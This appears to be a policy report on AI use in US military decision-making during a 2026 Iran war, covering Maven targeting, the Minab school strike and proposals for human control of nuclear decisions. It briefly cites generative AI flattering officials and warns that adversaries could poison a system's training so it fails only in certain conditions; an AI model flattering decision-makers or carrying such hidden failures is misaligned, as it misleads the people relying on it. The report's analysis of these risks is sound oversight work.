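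The late warning to travelers and the rushed deployment are the best evidence that the NSC staff was too small, because preparing for such consequences is ordinary NSC work. The closure of Hormuz is weaker evidence, because Trump had heard that Iran would probably close the strait, though he may have lacked a plan for responding. A larger group of advisers wouldn't necessarily have changed his mind either, since experiments have found that groups share many of their members' biases.

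The president therefore bypassed only part of the advisory process. The intelligence chiefs, the chairman and the vice president all had a chance to speak. The people missing were mostly lower-ranking officials, who would have developed objections into detailed alternatives.

### Whether a machine influenced the choice

No public evidence shows that a machine recommendation shaped Trump's decision to go to war. Accounts of the February meetings describe a foreign leader's presentation, an overnight assessment by analysts, and advice from officials. The analysts may well have used software that night, but nothing suggests it changed their conclusions. Trump reportedly questioned Grok before the raid on Venezuela, but no similar report about Iran has emerged.

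Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* relays a diplomat's view, recounted from memory, that Washington had presumably used AI for strategy as well. Marcus adds that generative AI's tendency to flatter users could have misled officials. The diplomat listed mistakes such as underestimating Iran's resilience, but governments have often made mistakes like these without AI.

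A less direct influence is more plausible. General Michael Kurilla, who ran CENTCOM before Admiral Brad Cooper, said the command had built a system that could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. This made a huge opening assault an option, and a president who knows the military can hit so much so quickly may more easily believe that a war will be short. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nobody has shown that this happened in Trump's case, and Netanyahu's promises and the earlier operations could explain his confidence just as well.

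Former NSC adviser Brianna Rosen warns more broadly that machines now influence decisions before those decisions reach the responsible person, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. Her warning applies much more to CENTCOM's work than to the meetings in the Situation Room.

### How Maven turns detections into targets

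The military calls the sequence from first intelligence to weapon launch the "kill chain". The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, now sits in the middle of it. In a video that Palantir posted in March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed how the software works. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Stanley as saying that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Further details come from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. Together they suggest roughly these steps:

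1. Satellites, intercepted communications and other sources feed data into Maven, which combines more than 150 inputs.
2. The software picks out possible targets. Intelligence databases supply others, such as buildings that analysts classified years ago.
3. A user moves a possible target into a workflow, where others can see and assess it.
4. Staff rank the targets and check how well each one serves the aims of the operation.
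5. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the proposed strikes.
6. A commander approves a strike, and a crew launches the weapon.

Officials told Bloomberg that the fourth step had taken hours of staff time in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. Earlier in 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco described air planners coordinating target lists largely in spreadsheets and slides. Either the practice changed quickly or Maven did only part of the work.

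The second step combines two different kinds of information, fresh detections and database records. A fresh detection, such as a missile launcher on a road, can be wrong because the software misreads an image. According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, though the software has changed a great deal since then. Even if every image is clear, a database record can be wrong because nobody has looked at the place again.

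Accounts of what Claude contributed differ slightly. Lyngaas reports that Claude and other tools sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer inside Maven. All three may describe the same job, since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone puts it forward. None shows how many of the final targets Claude first picked out. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military uses of Claude.

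American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 after one month, while Brennan gives more than 13,000 after 38 days. These totals average about 340 to 430 targets a day, well under half the first day's pace. Cooper said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

Some of this speed made people safer. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that intelligence about threats had reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. The case for speed is much stronger for warnings than for target lists, because a false missile warning may cause a pilot to waste fuel and time, while a false target may cause a planner to kill people.

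### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN.

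The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guards base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

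When the administration demanded an overwhelming assault in late February, analysts had to update thousands of old records in a hurry. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, reports that they began with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. That order was sensible if time was short, but it left fixed sites until later, and many of their records were more than ten years old when the bombing began.

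The databases carried warnings that such records needed checking. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* names two of these databases, the older MIDB and the newer, AI-powered MARS. A senior officer had to sign off before staff could add a flagged site to the target list. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders approved flagged targets anyway for "expediency", and that two sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

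The site then entered Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that the site passed through several human reviews while confidence in its classification stayed high. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

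If these accounts are right, people made two different mistakes with machines. The commanders overrode a correct warning, apparently because they were in a hurry rather than because they distrusted the database. The staff who assumed that Maven would catch bad records took the lack of an alert as reassurance, which is closer to automation bias. It is unclear whether the database warnings also appeared in Maven. If they did not, a reviewer there could have seen an entry with no warning for a site that another system had marked as doubtful.

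The original error in Minab was a human failure to update a record, and there is no good evidence that AI chose the school on its own or mistook it for a base in a photograph. A similar error occurred before this software existed, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 partly because targeting databases had the wrong location for it. In Minab, Maven probably helped move the wrong record quickly through a very long list. The officials who blame overreliance on AI and the company that blames the data both have a stake in who is held responsible, so the Pentagon's full report would be very useful. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months.

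After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to study the risk to civilians before attacks. Hegseth cut their staff by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. A review was not mandatory, and officials were unsure whether it would have caught the mistake. But the team would have looked for signs of civilian life such as a playground, which is relatively easy to recognize.

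The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Analysts normally do a third, more thorough stage of damage assessment after an important strike, but Cohen reports that nobody had ordered one by early July. A U.S. official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources also said CENTCOM had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, though the interviews might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. But Palantir later added a feature to Maven that checks the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target.

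### What Trump approved and what others settled

A president cannot review a target list this long. At two minutes each, reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets would take more than 33 hours. Trump approved a campaign, and other people made the decisions that put the school on the list.

| Question | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| Whether to attack Iran with Israel | Trump |
| How large the first assault would be | The administration demanded an overwhelming one, and CENTCOM planned it |
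| Which sites to strike on the first day | CENTCOM staff using Maven, with commanders' approval |
| Whether to use records marked as out of date | Senior commanders |
| Whether specialists would check for civilians | Hegseth, through staff cuts, and officials who left the remaining staff out |

However, commanders already had more freedom to strike before the war began. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration had lowered the level of authorization required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

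The size and date of the assault also determined how long reviewers could spend on each target. In a hypothetical case, 20 review teams each working 12 hours a day for three days would have 720 hours in total. That would allow about 43 minutes per target for 1,000 targets, or almost two and a half hours per target for 300. A president who asks for a bigger attack on the same date is therefore also asking for shorter reviews, even if nobody mentions it.

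Washington had some control over that date. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, who told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets differs from haste under attack, especially when the government starts the operation by choice. A surprise attack has to hit missile launchers and leaders before they move or hide, but there was much less reason to hurry with a building that had stood in the same place for years.

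Having presidents choose targets themselves would not solve this. Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara discussed individual targets in 1964 and still ordered strikes in response to an attack that almost certainly had not happened. A president could more usefully ask how many records on the target list are out of date and what would happen if the military waited a week to strike those sites. It is not known whether anyone gave Trump that information.

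### Human approval and human control

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. Nothing known about the Minab strike contradicts this, since people reviewed the target, approved it and launched the missiles.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, questioned the value of such approval. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports the objection that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A person may have too little time or information to challenge the software's recommendation. The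 list included no serving official, so no witness could describe how long CENTCOM's reviews take.

Hegseth was talking about who gives the order, while the witnesses were asking whether that person can judge it. A person can give an order without being able to judge it, so a human in the loop is a weak guarantee by itself. Unlike the cadets in the targeting experiments, the reviewers in Minab had little to compare with the machine's output, because they and the software apparently relied on the same record, which was old.

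Some senior officers share part of the concern. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops must "be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, AP reported. Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET told AP that the public often underestimates the military's caution, since commanders also want to avoid hitting the wrong target.

A chatbot error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring, but a careful check prevented it. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst had used AI a second time to put the false finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders were used to trusting. Officials found the mistake only when they examined the report more closely, shortly before the planned boarding.

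Boarding a Chinese ship was unusual and obviously dangerous, which may be why somebody took a second look. The school was one of more than a thousand targets. If officials look most closely at the decisions that seem most dangerous, they will give very little attention to many of the routine-looking targets on long lists produced by software.

### Thousands of strikes without a settlement

O'Connor's article is more careful than its headline, which blames AI for betraying the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their designers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on preventing civilian harm, said the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the results afterward. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so developers don't supply them.

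Feldstein's strategic criticism is that the software helps find and strike targets but does not show whether striking more of them will achieve the president's aims. In July, Cooper told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, but Iran had not given in.

Cooper says American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. The damage to missiles and bases may support part of that claim, but the closed strait is harder to reconcile with it. The destruction also did not produce the new government that Netanyahu had predicted. Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father, and the Revolutionary Guards stayed in control. American analysts had told Trump on February 12 that the uprising was unrealistic, so it would be unfair to blame Maven for the failure to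 produce a new government.

Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. By late August it had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members, according to Ynet's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the fighting, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in late November that talks had stalled and that both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start.

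In early December Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz until Washington met seven conditions. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that the American blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels, and that Trump no longer thought a deal was necessary. On December 5 Iran said explosions had hit five more tankers in the strait. The same day, Ratcliffe predicted that Iran would have no oil income by the end of the month, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 282*.

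Trump may soon have to decide again whether to support a larger attack. The Associated Press reported that Netanyahu nearly ordered new strikes but held off after failing to get American support. Netanyahu's office denied this. Trump said on December 4 that Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a new government.

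## Rules and proposals for keeping the decision in human hands

As far as the public record shows, people approved every American strike on Iran, including the one on the school in Minab. Most rules and promises about military AI require human approval and little else. They are firmest on nuclear weapons, but hardly any let outsiders check whether a government complies.

### What governments have promised

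The table quotes the key wording of the main texts and shows who could enforce them. The first five quotations come from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Liang (2026) quotes the sixth in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The last comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed in June.

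| Text | Key words | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nobody |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | People "take the ultimate responsibility" | China's leaders |
| Russian report, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Russia's leaders |
| American report, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | The president |
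| US defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" | Congress, through hearings and funding |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The defense secretary |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | The president and agency heads |

The nuclear states have not agreed on what these phrases mean, and according to the Arms Control Association the major ones are not discussing how to apply them. The texts also cover different things. The statement by Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, which Dumbacher worked on in government, covers only the final decision. The American report keeps wording that the United States, Britain and France adopted in 2022, and the word "informing" probably extends it to early warning and briefings. China's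 paper addresses responsibility, which a leader can accept even if software largely shaped the decision.

In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it considers human control of AI weapons an important constraint. But it opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. That objection is fair, but it also suits a government that doesn't want a binding rule. Winnefeld mentions that Russia reportedly has an automated retaliation system called "Dead Hand", and nobody outside Russia can check how it fits with the country's stated position.

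Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the fall of 2026. Trump wrote before their September summit in Washington that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). But they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

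Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for superintelligence, is the administration's term for AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a vaguer account from China's state news agency about keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Read literally, Bessent's wording lets a machine make the decision as long as a person is somehow involved.

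### American law

Section 1638 of Congress's annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 is a statement of policy, not a ban. Its clause on human action covers how the military carries out a president's nuclear decision, but not the software that helped the president make it.

The latest National Defense Authorization Act in force, for fiscal 2026, contains numerous provisions on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to create a steering committee on the future of AI, according to LawAI, and section 1533 provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Section 1061 requires the defense secretary to tell Congress about waivers of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, according to the U.S.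 Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

Congress may soon go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. According to Liang, the draft would also require the military to record how these systems select targets and to track failures and near misses. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own policy.

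The House and Senate had not agreed on a final text by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the legislation's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicts that Congress will resolve it together with the defense budget.

### The Pentagon's directive and the order to move faster

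The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," requires the military to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and people must be able to intervene if the weapons behave in unintended ways, according to a summary of the directive. Breaking Defense reported that when the department revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and later a co-author of the West Point experiment, told reporters that it does not ban any particular weapon.

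The directive covers a drone that picks its own targets but not software that recommends targets to a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. The directive would then cover software like Maven, though probably not a chatbot that summarizes intelligence for the NSC.

NSPM-11 ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In June, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less able to use their judgment. NSPM-11 itself requires testing and holds commanders accountable, but it creates no rights enforceable in court. It also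 rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security and the associated guidance.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a new chapter on the future describes a move toward "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements may be accurate, since the official was describing current practice, but together they suggest that this practice may not last.

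The government and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits on using Claude. In January, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The directive's definitions of autonomy came up in the dispute, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that they need updating. Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have stopped an official from using Claude to advise a president on whether to attack.

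### How a person can approve without judging

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires a person to select specific targets and authorize the attack. This usefully rules out machines that launch weapons by themselves, but it does not address what the person knows or how long they have to think.

Suppose software reports that an enemy is preparing mobile missiles for launch. It also selects the images analysts see, ranks three possible strikes and estimates the deaths from each. An analyst forwards the summary, a general presents it, and the president picks the second strike with four minutes left to decide. A person has selected the target and authorized the attack, so the requirement is met. But nobody has asked whether the missiles were moving for an exercise, and all their information came from one system.

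Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders will receive computer-generated menus of options that leave out the more creative ones. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes Shanahan's warning that merging many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in leaders.

Human approval protects people only if the reviewer would reject a bad recommendation. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommended strikes are wrong. A reviewer who approves all 100 lets through 10 bad strikes, while one who catches 8 of the errors lets through 2, yet both count as a human in the loop. The military could measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in exercises and counting how many they find.

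Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make one named person accountable for each engagement, review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage and keep a readable record of the software's reasoning. Accountability gives people a reason to be careful, but they would still need enough time to review a target list as long as the one for Iran.

Kimball proposes technical "firebreaks" that would stop automated actions from leading to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits. The firebreaks could not stop a president from acting on a bad machine recommendation.

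### A second official's consent

Some proposals would restrain a president who ignores advice by requiring a second official, usually the defense secretary, to agree to a nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle doubts that this would be constitutional, because it would give an unelected official a veto over the commander in chief. It might also be a weak check, since presidents choose their defense secretaries. In a real attack, the second official might be dead, out of reach or unwilling to agree.

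A longer list of eligible officials would make it easier to reach someone. If each of three officials has an 80 percent chance of being available in time, and these chances are independent, the president can reach at least one of them 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent of the time. But an attack on Washington could kill all three, and at other times the president could call the most compliant one. The rule makes more sense for a first strike with no deadline, when the president can wait for one named official.

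A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would instead require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. This is a much stronger check, but it is unclear how it would work if the country were already fighting a conventional war. Dumbacher thinks limits on first strikes are possible, but that the current bills are unlikely to pass.

### Certifying that an order is valid and lawful

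Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security experts, propose requiring the defense secretary to certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is lawful. A bill by Representative Scott Peters would require the defense secretary to certify both points to Congress before a first strike.

Certification is meant to guard against an unlawful order from a president who has bypassed the advisory process. The crews who launch the missiles do not know why they have received an order, so they cannot judge whether it is legal. Senior officers must make that judgment. They are not lawyers, but Knight-Boyle says military lawyers would almost certainly advise them. Certification would make two named officials responsible for that judgment.

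The safeguard Betts and Waxman propose would take time, so they make an exception for "conditions of enemy attack". But during a false alarm, officials would think those conditions existed, and the exception would remove the safeguard when they badly needed it. Critics also object that the safeguard amounts to another veto by unelected officials.

The law may not restrain a president much in wartime. Greg Weaver, a nuclear policy expert whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, would, for example, consider a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million American ones. An attorney general would have little choice but to rely on the planners' estimate and on whatever software helped produce it.

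### Waiting out an attack

A president who waits for warheads to land before responding cannot start a war over a false alarm. American policy already allows the president to wait, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the country did not have to rely on launching under attack. But if the attack is real, the United States could lose most of its land-based missiles by waiting. Congress has also limited cuts to that force. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* notes that section 1632 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act writes a minimum of 400 missiles into the U.S. Code.

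Winnefeld proposes a compromise called "decide under attack":

1. The president orders a response by submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles, to begin a few hours later.
2. If the warning proves false, the president cancels the order.
3. If the attack is real and kills the president, the military carries out the order.

An enemy that knew about this option would gain less by trying to kill the president first. The president could also change the response as more information came in.

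The main danger is that a president might order a response to a false alarm and then die or lose contact before canceling it. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely because several rare events would have to coincide. But these events might have the same cause, since a hacker who could fake a warning might also be able to cut the president's communications. Dumbacher expects the military to reject the proposal because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies.

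Former defense secretary William Perry and the arms control expert Tom Collina would go further and take land-based missiles off alert, so that no president could launch them within minutes. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were designed to stay on and often fail when crews restart them. He also warns that in a crisis each side would race to get its missiles ready first. The second objection is harder to answer, because new equipment could fix the guidance systems but would not remove the incentive to race.

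### Gaining decision time and using it better

In a 2019 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the government, Chambers and colleagues looked at ways to help people who would otherwise be overwhelmed. Some of these methods would give officials more time. Better intelligence about an enemy's preparations could let them develop options before a launch, and better damage assessment after a strike would give them longer to choose a response.

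To help the president use the available minutes better, the study also suggests a crisis handbook adapted to each president, more reliable conference lines, and briefings that put military language into plain terms. It adds that the procedure should not pressure the president to decide. In the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, the general applies this pressure by pointing at a clock. Non-nuclear strike options and forces that are harder to destroy could reduce the need to decide quickly.

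These improvements cost money, and preparing earlier is risky because an adversary might notice and start preparing too. According to the study, bad assumptions, groupthink and too much information can ruin a decision even when there is more time. The study argues against giving up the ability to launch quickly, because a president might need it and enemies would know it was gone.

Peter Feaver thinks missile defense could give a president time to decide by shooting down the first missiles. The administration has requested $17.5 billion for its Golden Dome missile defense program for fiscal 2027, according to Legal 500. But stopping a large attack would be extremely difficult, and Knight-Boyle points out that Russia or China could build more launchers to overwhelm the defense.

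### Independent warning channels

An independent channel protects against decisions in which everyone takes part but relies on the same wrong data. To be independent, it needs its own sensors and software, and people who can report a disagreement directly to the president's conference.

This means paying for equipment that looks redundant most of the time. Officers would also lose time comparing the two reports, so a good procedure would have them pass on any disagreement without waiting for someone to settle it.

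NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers, which could make their systems more independent of one another. But it also directs them to set up shared exchanges of data and models, which could spread the same error across those systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could feed false data to a system or tamper with its training so that it fails only in certain conditions. Knight-Boyle recommends constantly testing warning systems against cyberattacks and sees no obvious downside.

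### Error rates and sources with every recommendation

A president could better judge a machine recommendation if it came with its sources, their dates and the system's record in similar cases. Staff could put this in two sentences, such as "The software was wrong in 12 of the last 200 cases we checked. Its newest image is six hours old." The Senate draft's records of target selection and database of failures would help supply the numbers.

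A measured error rate is less reliable when there are few tests. A system that is wrong 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 20 tests, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score on 20 tests therefore cannot rule out an error rate of about one in seven.

Collecting these figures takes staff time, since someone has to check afterward whether each recommendation was right. The strongest objection is that a figure from exercises may be badly misleading in a war, when an enemy is trying to fool the system. Even in a nuclear attack, for which no track record exists, knowing where a claim came from would help an adviser ask whether two reports relied on the same source.

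### A required dissenting paper

Staff often remove doubts from a proposal as it moves up to the president. A rule that every military option must reach the president with a written case against it would help prevent this. The rule would also help when a president consults only a few advisers, because someone left out of the meeting could still write the case against the option.

Alexander George's criticism of devil's advocates applies here too, because people would soon learn to ignore an objection that the same office had to write every time. The author should actually disagree and have the same access to intelligence as the planners. One page would be enough if the author named the weakest assumption, the best alternative and the evidence that would change their mind. When nobody disagrees, that should be recorded instead of an invented objection.

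The main drawbacks of having critics write objections are the time it takes and a greater risk of leaks, which matters for a surprise attack. Nobody can write a new paper during a ten-minute nuclear conference, but planners prepare nuclear options years in advance. Critics could write their objections then, and staff could print them beside each option in the president's book.

### Rehearsals that include the president

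Winnefeld, who watched many exercises as head of NORAD, thinks a president is very likely to be uncertain in the few minutes available. Practice could prepare everyone for this. Chambers and colleagues recommend exercises for senior advisers, and NSPM-11 orders an AI training curriculum for national security staff, but neither would do much to prepare a president who had never taken part.

Useful exercises would sometimes include a false warning, a missing adviser or a high-confidence software recommendation that turns out to be wrong. The president could practice asking for the original evidence and ordering a delay. If every exercise ended with a launch, launching might come to feel normal.

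Rehearsals take up the president's time, and leaked details of how a president hesitates would help an enemy. The larger obstacle is that nobody can make a president attend. Congress could require the Pentagon to offer rehearsals and report whether they took place, but the president could still send someone else.

### The deterrence case for sole authority

Defenders of sole authority argue that an enemy would attack only if it thought it could prevent most of the retaliation. When the president alone can order a launch, the enemy must stop that order or destroy the forces that would carry it out. Requiring two people to approve a launch could make retaliation easier to prevent, because killing or isolating either one might be enough. Even a small chance of success could tempt a government that expected to be attacked itself.

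Speed also makes planning harder for an enemy, whose missiles might hit empty silos. Chambers and colleagues add that a president might want to strike quickly to limit further attacks or persuade an enemy to stop. Allies without nuclear weapons also have an interest in that speed, since they rely on the US promise to defend them.

This argument for letting one person order a nuclear strike is strongest for retaliation against a large attack. Even then, it is weaker than it sounds, because submarines at sea could still respond hours later. It does much less to justify letting that person start a nuclear war when no attack is under way. But allies might worry about limits on first use, since some rely on the threat of first use to deter a conventional invasion.

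Knight-Boyle reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available system while nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating them would remove the risk. But deterrence still allows a president to rehearse decisions and to see the sources behind recommendations. A president could order disclosure, dissenting papers and exercises immediately without giving up any authority. The next president could cancel them just as easily, as Trump did with Biden's memorandum on AI.
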